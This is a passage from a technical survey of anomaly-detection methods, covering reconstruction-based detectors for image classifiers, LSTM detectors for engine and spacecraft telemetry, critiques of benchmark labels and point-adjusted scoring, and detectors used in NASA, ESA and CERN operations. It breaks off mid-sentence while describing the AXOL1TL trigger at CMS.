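Reconstructing features instead of pixels made detection much worse until Zhou corrected the error for the length of the feature vector. The failure resembles complexity bias, since an input that produces weak features can have a low reconstruction error even when those features are reconstructed poorly.

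The method also depends on the classifier being very confident about familiar images. To increase that confidence, Zhou trained the classifiers without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Adding the detector to a finished classifier does not change its accuracy, but training without weight decay lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78% to 77% for one classifier, Wide-ResNet, and from 77% to 72% for another, DenseNet.

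Even after this change, the results with DenseNet were mixed. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the detector missed 14.6% of resized LSUN photographs, while an earlier ensemble of five classifiers missed 0.8%. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also reconstructs features, but it first adds noise to them and trains a network to remove it in steps.

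### How much reconstruction adds to class distance

*READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) uses an ordinary image autoencoder but passes both the image and its reconstruction through the classifier and measures the distance between their features. It then adds the distance from the image's features to the nearest class. One version uses Mahalanobis distances and works with an already trained classifier. Another retrains the classifier and uses Euclidean distances.

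They tested each part separately with CIFAR-10 as normal data and nine other image collections as anomalies. For the finished classifier, the average AUROC was 0.902 with class distance alone, 0.754 with reconstruction error alone and 0.908 with both. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, adding reconstruction error to class distance reduced the share of missed anomalies from 46.3% to 37.6%. Retraining the classifier helped much more, reducing the share missed with class distance alone from 46.3% to 13.7%. For the retrained classifier, reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of only 0.591, and adding it to class distance reduced the share missed from 13.7% to 12.4%.

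Jiang and colleagues also found complexity bias, so they adjusted the score using each image's size after lossless compression. If that size is within the middle 90% of sizes for the training images, they halve the weight of the reconstruction error. Unusually simple or complex images keep the full weight, so they score as more anomalous. With the finished classifier, this reduced the share of missed anomalies from 37.6% to 33.3%. A small adjustment to the input image before scoring reduced it further, to 28.5%.

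The full method does worse than this average on anomalies that look like the normal data. It missed 10.3% of texture photographs but 76.5% of CIFAR-100 images, which show different objects from CIFAR-10 in a similar style. A detector that used only the classifier's highest class probability missed fewer of the CIFAR-100 images, 62.9%. The method is therefore better at detecting a different style of image than a new kind of object, but a guard for a classifier often needs to detect new kinds of objects.

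### A benchmark for controllers

A controller's actions affect the inputs it receives later, so a fault can show up in how its observations change even if each observation looks ordinary. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. It used only one environment, LunarLander-v3, which simulates landing a spacecraft. The controller receives eight numbers, including position, velocity and tilt, and chooses one of four engine commands.

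Mittag and colleagues trained the detectors on 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. The test runs lasted up to 500 steps, and the faults began at step 166. Five faults altered the recorded observations by adding noise, setting readings to zero, shuffling values over time, shifting them to a new range or delaying them by up to ten steps. The other four acted during the simulation. One made an engine command stick, one enlarged the spacecraft's movements, one enlarged them only when the main engine fired, and one enlarged them gradually.

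Some anomaly scores rise towards the end of a run even when nothing is wrong. Comparing each faulty run with a normal run at the same time steps controls for this, and it lowered the average AUROC of one detector, which measures how fast similar trajectories move apart, from 0.901 to 0.539.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
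| Probabilistic dynamics model | Error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over a short period | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity compared with the training data | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variation between several predictors | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |
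| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the training mean | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories move apart | 0.539 | 74.2% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Deviation accumulated over time | 0.495 | 80.6% | 146 |

The autoencoder ranked fifth by AUROC and was not the best detector for any fault. Its AUROC was 0.015 below that of ensemble disagreement. With only one controller tested in one environment, that difference is too small to favour either method. The autoencoder's false-alarm rate at 95% recall ranged from 3.3% to 94.9% depending on the fault, so the average is a poor guide to its performance on a particular fault.

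A delayed observation is an ordinary observation from a moment earlier, so a model that reconstructs one state at a time should reconstruct it about as well as any other. A dynamics model can detect that the spacecraft did not respond to an engine command as expected. Even so, its AUROC for delayed observations was only 0.697, though that was the highest of the eight. The dynamics model beat the autoencoder overall, but it also uses the controller's action and an ensemble of networks, so the result does not show how much forecasting alone helps.

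The best detector by AUROC was also the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and many faults produced scores above normal for that time step but still below the threshold. When the fault affected only the main engine, the detector raised no alarm in any run. Detection with time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC and took 49 steps on average to raise an alarm. These results could change with another controller or with camera images, and Mittag and colleagues present the ranking as a demonstration of the benchmark.

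### What a monitor can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by documents and test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument covers the operational design domain, a defined set of conditions such as certain types of road and weather. According to Hodge and colleagues, out-of-distribution detection can help show when the system has left those conditions and the argument no longer applies. An alarm can then switch the system to a safer mode or prompt a person to take over. Engineers can also use recorded alarms to decide when to collect more data, retrain the model and revise the safety case.

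Hodge and colleagues recommend stating the detector's requirements in numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given recall. They consider missed anomalies more important than AUROC in safety-critical systems, but too many false alarms can slow the system and make operators distrust it.

They also warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a component that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the other 1%. The harm depends on how the system responds. In the emergency brake, a false alarm from the autoencoder can stop the car from braking for a pedestrian. In a delivery robot that slows down whenever its monitor raises an alarm, the same mistake may only delay the delivery. The safety case therefore has to cover the response to an alarm as well as the detector. The autoencoder is off for pedestrians within 10 metres, so the emergency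 brake's safety case has to rely on other evidence at that range.

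## LSTM detectors tested on recorded sensor and spacecraft data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the anomalies themselves, for example by leaving out a digit, blurring a photograph or breaking a simulated sensor. Recordings from engines and spacecraft contain faults that really happened. Such a fault may consist of ordinary values in the wrong order, like a temperature that stops following its daily cycle, so the detector has to learn how readings follow one another. An LSTM can learn this because it carries a memory $c_t$ from each reading to the next:

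$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is new information from the current reading, $f_t$ is the fraction of the old memory that the network keeps, and $i_t$ is the fraction of the new information that it adds. The network computes both fractions at every step. If $f_t$ stays at 0.99, 37% of a stored value is left after 100 steps, compared with almost nothing after ten steps if it stays at 0.5.

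### Reconstructing a window of readings

*LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection* (Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) describes a detector for machines such as earth diggers, whose load and manual controls may change without the sensors recording it. This makes forecasts unreliable, so the model instead reconstructs a window of readings after seeing all of it.

One LSTM, the encoder, reads a window of $L$ readings, $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(L)}$, in order. Its final state is the code, which has the same size for any window length. A second LSTM, the decoder, starts from this code and reconstructs the readings in reverse order. During training, the decoder receives the true reading $x^{(i)}$ when it reconstructs $x^{(i-1)}$. In use, it receives its own reconstruction of $x^{(i)}$ instead. Sensor readings often change slowly, so a decoder with access to the true readings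 could reproduce much of an anomaly by repeating the last value it received.

To turn errors into a score, Malhotra and colleagues run the trained model on normal windows held back from training. Each time step gives an error vector $e = |x - \hat{x}|$ with one number per sensor. They fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to these vectors and score each new one by

$$a = (e - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e - \mu).$$

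This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, applied here to errors instead of codes. It keeps a sensor that the model always reproduces badly from dominating the score. For a single sensor with a mean error of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, errors of 0.18 and 0.02 both score 16. The score can therefore flag an input that the model reproduces unusually well, which plain reconstruction error never does.

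Where they had enough labelled anomalies, they chose the threshold and the code width to maximise

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. F1 is the case $\beta = 1$, and a smaller $\beta$ gives precision more weight. They used 0.05 or 0.1, which makes recall count for very little.

### Results on engines, electricity demand and a heartbeat

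The power data cover one year of electricity demand, and a week is anomalous if demand on any weekday is as low as on a weekend. The engine data come from 12 sensors, whose readings Malhotra and colleagues reduced to a single variable by principal component analysis. One engine had a control with two settings, and the other had one that could take any value in a range and changed often.

| Data | Window length | Code width | Precision | Recall | Recall divided by false-alarm rate |
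|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand | 84 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 33.0 |
| Space shuttle valve | 500 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| Engine, predictable | 30 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| Engine, unpredictable | 30 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.01 | No false alarms |
| Heartbeat (ECG) | 208 | 45 | 1.00 | 0.005 | No false alarms |

Recall is so low partly because of how the data were labelled. When a window contained an anomaly, the researchers labelled every reading in it as anomalous, including the ordinary ones. For the engines, they knew only the date of a repair, so they assumed that the last few runs before it were anomalous and the first few after it were normal. A detector that flags only the abnormal moments has low recall under these labels because it doesn't flag the ordinary readings labelled as anomalous.

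Precision would be lower in daily use if anomalies were rarer than in the test data. The share of test readings labeled anomalous, calculated from precision and the ratio in the last column, was about a quarter for power demand and about half for the shuttle valve and the predictable engine. If only 1% of readings were anomalous, the shuttle detector, with its ratio of 4.9, would have a precision of about 0.05 instead of 0.83.

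For both engines, the code contained more numbers than the input window, so these models had no bottleneck in the usual sense. They still partly separated normal from anomalous readings, perhaps because it is difficult for a recurrent network to store 30 values and reproduce them in order.

Malhotra and colleagues also compared the model with their earlier LSTM forecaster. The forecaster did better on power demand, with an $F_{0.1}$ of 0.90 against 0.77. On the unpredictable engine, its precision was 0.03 and reconstruction's was 0.96, but these figures are not comparable because, together with the ratios, they imply that under 2% of readings were anomalous in the forecaster's test and about three quarters in the reconstruction test. The ratios don't depend on that share, and they still favour reconstruction, by 7.6 to 1.9. Forecasting therefore seems to work better for machines that follow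 a routine, and reconstruction for machines that a person controls.

### Forecasting spacecraft telemetry one channel at a time

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) uses forecasts because spacecraft mostly follow a routine and engineers know which commands they have sent. The data is telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft sends to Earth, with a separate channel for each measured quantity. The team collected 105 anomalies in 82 channels from NASA incident reports. Of these, 69 came from SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture, and 36 from the Mars rover Curiosity.

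They trained a separate LSTM for each channel, because LSTMs are poor at predicting many outputs at once and because an alarm from a single-channel model shows which channel has the problem. Each network had two hidden layers of 80 units and predicted the channel's next value from the previous 250 time steps. Its inputs were the channel's own readings and a record of which spacecraft modules had sent or received commands, but not what the commands were. It could therefore learn that a heater's temperature rises after a command to the heating module.

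For each anomaly, the network trained on about two days of data and then ran on a five-day span around the anomaly. Its predictions were off by 5.5% on average for SMAP and 6.8% for Curiosity, whose activities vary more.

Even a good forecaster makes a large error when a normal signal jumps, so Hundman and colleagues smooth the errors with an exponentially weighted average:

$$s_t = \alpha e_t + (1 - \alpha)\,s_{t-1}.$$

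With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, a single error of 1 after a run of zeros raises the smoothed error to only 0.1, while ten such errors in a row raise it to 0.65.

### A threshold that follows recent errors

A fixed threshold would not suit hundreds of channels with different units and noise levels, so they recalculate it for each batch from the previous 2,100 smoothed errors. The candidates are

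$$\epsilon = \mu + z\sigma, \qquad z = 2.5,\ 3.0,\ \dots,\ 10.0,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the smoothed errors. For each candidate, they remove all errors above it and measure how far the mean and the standard deviation fall. They choose the candidate that maximises

$$\frac{\Delta\mu/\mu + \Delta\sigma/\sigma}{n + r^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of errors removed and $r$ is the number of continuous runs that they form. The numerator rewards a threshold that removes the most extreme errors, and the denominator penalises one that flags too much, especially in many separate places.

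Suppose that of 200 smoothed errors, 190 equal 1, five in a row equal 11, and five scattered singly equal 6. The mean is 1.375 and the standard deviation is 1.73. With $z = 2.5$ the threshold is 5.7, which flags all ten large errors in six runs. Removing them lowers the mean by 27% and the standard deviation by 100%, so the score is 1.27/(10 + 36), or about 0.03. With $z = 3$ the threshold is 6.6, which flags only the run of five. Removing those lowers the mean by 18% and the standard deviation by 54%, so the score is 0.72/(5 + 1), or 0.12. The higher threshold has the higher score, so it is the one used, and the scattered errors are not flagged.

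The method doesn't assume Gaussian errors, and the smoothed errors failed a normality test in every channel. But it always chooses one of the candidate thresholds, so it flags something whenever any error is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the spacecraft is healthy.

### Pruning weak detections

Pruning removes detections that barely stand out. Hundman and colleagues list the highest error in each flagged run from largest to smallest, followed by the highest unflagged error, and compute the percentage drop from each value to the next. They keep every run before the last drop larger than a minimum $p$ as an anomaly and reclassify the rest as normal.

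In their example, two flagged runs peak at 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the highest unflagged error is 0.00994. The drop from the first peak to the second is 23%, and the drop from the second peak to the highest unflagged error is 7%. With $p$ at 10%, the first run remains an anomaly, but the second doesn't because its peak is too close to the ordinary errors below it.

Without pruning, the detector found 89 of the 105 anomalies (84.8% recall) and raised 93 false alarms (48.9% precision). With pruning and $p$ at 13%, it found 84 anomalies (80.0% recall) and raised 12 false alarms (87.5% precision). A rule that assumed Gaussian errors also reached 87.5% precision, but found only 70 anomalies. Hundman and colleagues tuned the settings to balance precision and recall in this experiment, so the gain from pruning might be smaller on new data.

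Hundman and colleagues divided the anomalies into point anomalies, which a well-set alarm limit would probably catch, and contextual ones, whose values are unusual only for that moment. With pruning, the detector found 90.3% of the 62 point anomalies and 69.0% of the 43 contextual ones. (The second figure is slightly inconsistent with the overall recall, which implies 28 out of 43, or 65%.) The contextual result matters more, because ordinary alarm limits already catch many point anomalies. But they did not test a simpler forecaster on the same channels, so the experiment doesn't show that an LSTM was necessary.

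An alarm counted as correct if it overlapped a labelled anomaly at any point. Hundman and colleagues call their precision "overly optimistic" because every test span contained an anomaly and they left out channels without anomalies. On SMAP, the pruned detector raised 10 false alarms in about 300 days of single-channel data. If channels without anomalies have the same false-alarm rate, the more than 700 channels in NASA's pilot would produce over 20 false alarms a day.

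### Easy anomalies and doubtful labels

The NASA recordings became a standard test for new detectors. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, looked at plots of these and three other popular collections and concluded that researchers should abandon all four. In about half the NASA cases, the readings change by many orders of magnitude during the anomaly. In others, a varying signal suddenly becomes constant, which one line of code can detect by checking for three equal readings in a row. Wu and Keogh judged perhaps 10% of the cases to be mildly challenging.

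The 43 contextual anomalies don't necessarily contradict this estimate. For example, a frozen sensor may be stuck at an ordinary value, so an alarm limit misses it, but finding it doesn't require a neural network.

Wu and Keogh measured how easy the anomalies in a collection from Yahoo were to detect. One-line rules solved 316 of 367 series, or 86%. Wu and Keogh used the labels to find suitable parameters for each series, so the result shows that the anomalies stand out clearly, but not that a one-line rule would have found them without labels.

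Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In one channel from Curiosity, the signal freezes three times in almost the same way, but only one freeze is labelled. A detector that finds all three gets two false alarms, while one that finds only the labelled freeze gets a perfect score. The labels in a record of New York taxi demand mark five anomalies, such as Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that were equally worth labelling, including Independence Day and a large street protest.

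In many NASA series, anomalies also take up an unrealistic share of the data. In three channels, one continuous anomaly covers more than half of the test data, and in about a dozen others, an anomaly covers at least a third. Many anomalies come near the end of the recording, so a rule that always flags the last reading would often be right.

Wu and Keogh's replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has exactly one anomaly in each test series, which the detector must locate. Wu and Keogh confirmed some of the anomalies with a second instrument. For example, one abnormal pulse coincides with an abnormal heartbeat in an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time.

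### How one hit can count as a hundred

Long anomalies distort evaluations most when detectors are scored with point adjustment, a rule that counts every step of a labelled anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. The rule is reasonable in that an engineer needs only one alarm to start investigating, but Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that it can make random scores look like the output of an excellent detector.

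If a detector raises alarms at random at a fraction $q$ of all steps, the probability that at least one falls within an anomaly of $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - q)^T.$$

With alarms at 5% of steps, random guessing catches an anomaly of 100 steps 99.4% of the time.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps, including ten anomalies of 100 steps each. Random alarms on 5% of steps would flag about 50 anomalous steps and 450 normal ones, giving a precision of 0.10, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.07. After point adjustment, about 994 anomalous steps count as detected instead of 50, while the false alarms remain at 450. Precision rises to 0.69, recall to 0.99 and F1 to 0.81.

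The inflation grows with the length of the anomaly. If the same 1,000 anomalous steps form one continuous event, random alarms at 0.5% of steps detect it 99.3% of the time. They also flag about 45 normal steps, so the adjusted F1 is about 0.98 when they detect the event. Several NASA channels have anomalies this long.

USAD, a detector built from autoencoders, has an F1 of 0.927 on the Curiosity data with point adjustment and 0.211 without it. Kim and colleagues recommend also comparing new detectors with an untrained network. Such a network can do well on easy data because, if its output is always close to zero, its reconstruction error is about the size of the input, which is enough to find readings that are far too high or too low.

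Hundman and colleagues also accepted any overlap as a hit, but they did not use point adjustment. They counted each anomaly once, whatever its length, and each separate false alarm once. Under that rule, the random alarms in the example would overlap all or nearly all of the ten anomalies, but more than 400 would be false alarms, for a precision of about 0.02.

Some researchers still use point adjustment. Wani and Sarangi (2026), in *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, report an F1 of 0.953 for their small autoencoder on the New York taxi record. They applied point adjustment and chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, which an engineer could not do without labels. They scored it against the five labels that Wu and Keogh criticise, so a high F1 shows only that the detector agrees with labels that may be wrong. Their autoencoder may still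 be better than the larger models in their comparison, but these scores are weak evidence of that.

### Measures to replace point adjustment

Kim and colleagues propose applying the adjustment only if the detector has flagged at least $K$ per cent of the anomaly. With $K = 20$, random alarms at 5% of steps would need at least 20 hits within 100 steps, which happens about once in ten million anomalies. In *Navigating the Metric Maze*, Sørbø and Ruocco (2023) suggest a composite F-score for cases where one alarm during an anomaly is enough. This score combines the share of anomalies hit at least once and the precision calculated before any adjustment. The random alarms in the example still find 99% of the anomalies, but their precision stays at 0.10, so the score is 0.18.

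*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random scores could also do well on the newer measures, using the 250 series of the UCR archive and five other collections, including both NASA sets. A single random run rarely came close to the best real detector. It reached 90% of that detector's result on at most 11% of series under the weakest measure, affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly. The figure was at most 5% for measures based on the AUROC and at most 2% for those based on precision and recall.

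When Lyu kept only the best of several random runs, random scores reached the 90% mark on a quarter of the series after three runs with affiliation-F1 and about ten with measures related to the AUROC. Measures based on precision and recall barely changed on most of the data.

When a series has very few anomalies, picking the best of several attempts can inflate the AUROC. If one step in 10,000 is anomalous, the AUROC of a random score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of ten attempts averages 0.91. At that AUROC, about 900 normal steps still score higher than the anomaly, so a threshold low enough to catch it gives a precision of about 0.001. A researcher who tries many settings and reports the best result makes the same kind of selection.

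Re-evaluations without point adjustment have mostly favoured simple methods. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) summarises earlier work in which principal component analysis and single-channel autoencoders beat complex deep models under stricter measures. It also cites evidence that leading deep detectors effectively learn linear mappings. If so, the proofs about linear models may describe these detectors better than one would expect from their complicated designs. *PaAno* (2026) likewise attributes an "illusion of effectiveness" to point adjustment and tuned thresholds. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that there is still no agreed replacement for point adjustment, and *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it is still unclear which detectors are best.

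### The European Space Agency benchmark

*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger test, built with these criticisms in mind. It covers two missions with 176 channels, 17.5 years of telemetry and about 1.55 billion data points. Spacecraft engineers and machine learning researchers labelled 844 events, which take up 1.8% of the data points in Mission 1 and 0.6% in Mission 2. The benchmark excludes a third mission, partly because its few anomalies were too easy to detect.

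Many of the labels mark rare nominal events, which are unusual but planned, such as manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. In Mission 2 these make up 613 of the 644 events, and the other 31 are anomalies. A reset is a rare nominal event if engineers commanded it and an anomaly if they didn't. The telemetry may look alike in both cases, so a detector without access to the commands may be unable to tell them apart. No detector in the benchmark can explicitly separate the two kinds of event, so the main results count both as events to find.

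Kotowski and colleagues score whole events but correct the precision:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \times \text{TNR}.$$

$TP$ is the number of events found, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and TNR is the share of normal time that the detector leaves unflagged. The TNR factor gives a precision of 0 to a detector that raises one endless alarm. Without it, that detector would get a precision of 1, because its alarm would overlap every event and it would have no separate false alarms.

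They tested an adapted version of Hundman and colleagues' forecaster. One network predicts all the channels together, because training a separate one for each would have taken months on a single computer. Their pruning is also much simpler. They ignore any window whose smoothed errors stay below 0.007, a value they chose by inspecting errors in the training data. Each entry in the table gives precision, then recall. The small sets have 6 channels for Mission 1 and 11 for Mission 2.

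| Detector | Mission 1, small set | Mission 1, all channels | Mission 2, small set | Mission 2, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM forecaster | 0.148, 0.894 | 0.007, 0.946 | 0.188, 0.986 | 0.052, 0.992 |
| LSTM forecaster, pruned | 0.999, 0.424 | 0.050, 0.870 | 0.978, 0.540 | 0.058, 0.964 |
| VAE, threshold at 5 standard deviations | 0.063, 0.338 | 0.005, 0.804 | 0.064, 1.000 | 0.008, 0.994 |
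| Isolation forest on short windows | <0.001, 0.738 | – | 0.951, 0.940 | 0.034, 0.746 |
| Any value over 5 standard deviations from the mean | 0.288, 0.169 | 0.002, 0.761 | 0.061, 1.000 | 0.203, 0.972 |

On the small set from Mission 1, the pruned LSTM raised almost no false alarms but missed more than half the events. Many of the missed events were probably harmless, since its $F_{0.5}$ rose from 0.786 to 0.968 when Kotowski and colleagues counted only real anomalies. If precision was still close to 1, recall was about 0.86. This was the best result for an LSTM in the benchmark, although it depends on a hand-picked cut-off that may not suit another mission.

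The isolation forest did best on the small set from Mission 2, where most events are planned and cause large, sudden changes. Its precision on Mission 1 was below 0.001, too low to be useful. Kotowski and colleagues explain that the LSTM has particular trouble with Mission 2 because the telemetry has no clear cycle and contains many commanded events that the network cannot forecast.

With all channels, every detector had low precision, and the highest precision came from a simple limit at five standard deviations on Mission 2. An alarm in any channel counts as an alarm for the whole spacecraft, so more channels produce more false alarms. If each channel had a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, independently of the others, 6 channels would produce at least one on 6% of days and 58 channels on 44%. The full sets also contain more events, and harder ones, but that doesn't explain the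 whole decline. When Kotowski and colleagues trained the LSTM on all channels and scored it only on the small sets, its precision was much lower than after training on the small sets alone.

High recall on Mission 2 mostly means finding planned events. The test data contain only 9 real anomalies, and no detector identified them accurately.

### Retraining every month

Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues reported better results on the same two missions in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (September 2026). For Mission 1 they used an LSTM autoencoder like that of Malhotra and colleagues, with windows of 64 steps and a code of 16 numbers. It needed no labels. They trained it on one month of telemetry, tested it on the next, then retrained it so it could adapt as the spacecraft aged.

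The threshold comes from extreme value theory, which describes the upper tail of a distribution. They take the 98th percentile $u$ of the scores and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, with shape $\xi$ and scale $\sigma$, to the amounts by which the top 2% exceed it. The threshold that a share $\alpha$ of scores should exceed is then

$$T = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{0.02}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right].$$

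They set $\alpha$ to 0.01. For example, if $u = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\xi = 0.2$, the threshold is about 1.37. To prevent sudden changes, they move the threshold only 5% of the way from the old value to the new one each month. After a lasting change in the errors, the threshold would take 14 months to move halfway to its new level.

On Mission 1 the detector reached a precision of 0.852 and a recall of 0.408, for an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.700. The best $F_{0.5}$ in the original benchmark with all channels was 0.061. The Mission 2 detector combined clustering with local outlier factor instead of using an LSTM, and reached a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.621.

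The improvement on Mission 1 is large, but the two tests differ in ways that probably favour the newer one. Kotowski and colleagues trained on the first half of each mission and tested on the second. Alcarria and colleagues tested from the second month onwards, so their score for Mission 1 includes an early period with many events, during which the running $F_{0.5}$ was above 0.9. They also merged alarms less than six hours apart, which reduces the number of separate false alarms.

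Alcarria and colleagues chose a different detection method for each mission after analysing its complete telemetry, including the months they later tested on. An engineer with a new satellite would have to choose using only the first few months of telemetry. The methods also flag about 2% of normal time as anomalous on Mission 1 and 20% on Mission 2, which is about 8 and 73 days of false alarms a year.

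## Detectors in daily use on spacecraft data and at the Large Hadron Collider

When researchers test a detector on recorded data with labelled anomalies, they can count how many it misses. Operators have no such labels in daily use. They see every false alarm because they have to investigate it, but they learn of a missed anomaly only if it causes trouble later or another check finds it. Daily use therefore provides much better evidence about a detector's precision than about its recall.

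### How many alarms a low false-alarm rate produces

Suppose a detector scores a million values a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of the normal ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, which would take more than 80 hours to check at five minutes each. If ten of the million values are truly anomalous and the detector flags all ten, its precision is only about 1%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0002% to produce only two false alarms a day.

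Merging neighbouring alarms reduces their number. If the 1,000 flagged values come in runs of 20 and each run counts as one alarm, there are 50 alarms, or about one every half hour.

### NASA's pilot on the SMAP satellite

In October 2017, Hundman and colleagues began a pilot of their LSTM forecaster with the engineers who operate SMAP, NASA's soil moisture satellite. The forecaster monitored more than 700 of the satellite's data channels in near real time. At one value per channel per minute, this came to over a million values a day. The team retrained the models every three days.

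The pilot found several confirmed anomalies, but false alarms were a major obstacle to making the detector central to the engineers' work. According to Hundman and colleagues, investigating even a couple of false alarms can discourage engineers, because they already have procedures that work and little spare time. The team therefore gave precision more weight in the pilot than in their experiment on recorded anomalies.

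One of their remedies was a minimum score for channels that raised too many alarms. If the smoothed errors in a channel have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a run of errors above the threshold $\epsilon$ peaks at $e_{\max}$, the score of that run is

$$s = \frac{e_{\max} - \epsilon}{\mu + \sigma}.$$

With $\mu = 0.02$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a peak of 0.08 scores 1 and a peak of 0.20 scores 5. If engineers have rejected several alarms in this channel that scored up to 1.2, they can set the minimum score just above 1.2. The system then ignores the first peak and still reports the second. Hundman and colleagues found this minimum important for precision, because some normal spacecraft behaviour is infrequent but recurs at regular intervals.

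The minimum score can also hide a detector's mistakes. It removes false alarms that the engineers would have noticed, but a real fault with a score of 1 in the same channel would also raise no alarm. Frequent retraining carries a similar risk because a slowly developing fault could become part of the normal data.

Slides from NASA JPL (2020), which ran the pilot, give slightly different dates and numbers, with about 750 channels monitored from August 2017 to May 2018. The slides list several verified events, including a partial solar eclipse on 15 February 2018. The eclipse presumably reduced the sunlight on the satellite's solar panels, so the telemetry was unusual although nothing was broken. Whether such an alarm is useful depends on whether the engineers already knew about the eclipse.

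The team also ran the system on data from about two months before SMAP's radar failed in 2015. It flagged many of the telemetry oddities that reviewers had found after the failure. This is encouraging, but the team already knew the radar had failed, and the result doesn't show how many false alarms an engineer would have had to check at the time to find those warnings.

### Planned events, noise and lasting faults

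The German Space Operations Center, which has used a monitoring system called ATHMoS since 2022, has had similar trouble with false alarms. *Three years of ATHMoS* (2025) describes how operational experience led the system's developers to add a step that reclassifies alarms caused by manoeuvres and maintenance. These events are planned but rare in the telemetry, like most of the labelled events in the European Space Agency's benchmark.

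*Real-Time Anomaly Detection System for Data Quality Monitoring in the CMS ECAL* describes how the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) used an autoencoder during the 2022–2026 run to monitor its electromagnetic calorimeter, which measures the energy of electrons and photons. Fixed rules already covered known problems, and the autoencoder was meant to find rare or unforeseen ones.

The method accounts for how anomalies behave over time and how the calorimeter's response varies by location. Information about time can greatly reduce false alarms because many equipment faults persist, unlike random noise. If noise alone pushes a region above the threshold in 1% of independent readings, the chance of it doing so three times in a row is one in a million. *Anomaly Detection Based on Machine Learning for the CMS Electromagnetic Calorimeter* (2025) reports a very low false discovery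 rate, which is the share of alarms that are false. This rate does not measure how many faults the system missed.

### What a trigger does

The CMS collaboration, which tested the Wasserstein normalised autoencoder on simulated jets, also uses anomaly detectors to decide which collisions to record. The LHC brings bunches of protons together 40 million times a second, and CMS can store only about 1,000 of these events a second for detailed analysis. The system that chooses them is called a trigger. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes its two stages. The first runs on programmable chips and has about four microseconds to decide on each event. It keeps about 100,000 events a second, or one in 400. The second runs on ordinary processors and reduces the rate to about 1,000 a second.

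An event that the first stage rejects cannot be recovered. CMS has 141 conventional algorithms at this stage, each of which selects events with a specific feature, such as a particle above a certain energy. They could all miss new particles that produce only low-energy debris or a combination that nobody thought to look for. CMS therefore added two anomaly detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which recorded collisions in 2024.

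False alarms are much less of a problem at the Large Hadron Collider than on a satellite, because nobody has to investigate each one. They do use up recording capacity, so physicists fix the number of events a detector may select and set the threshold to match. Selecting 1,000 events a second out of 40 million means flagging 0.0025% of them. The AUROC is a poor measure of performance at such a low rate, because nearly all of the curve covers false-alarm rates too high for a trigger to use.

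Both detectors train on "zero bias" data, which are events that CMS records at random, regardless of what they contain. Almost all of these events are ordinary, and any unknown particles among them would be too rare to have much influence on training. Random recording also lets physicists see some of what the trigger discards, but it will probably miss very rare events. If a process occurs in one event in a billion, a random sample of ten million events has about a 1% chance of containing an example.

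### AXOL1TL: from the encoder to the reconstruction error

AXOL1TL is a variational autoencoder. Its inputs are the momentum and direction of up to ten jets, four electrons or photons and four muons, together with the missing transverse momentum, an imbalance that can indicate an unseen particle. It has 50 nanoseconds to produce a score. To meet this limit, the first versions ran only the encoder and never reconstructed the event. The code has eight numbers, and the score was the sum of their squared means:

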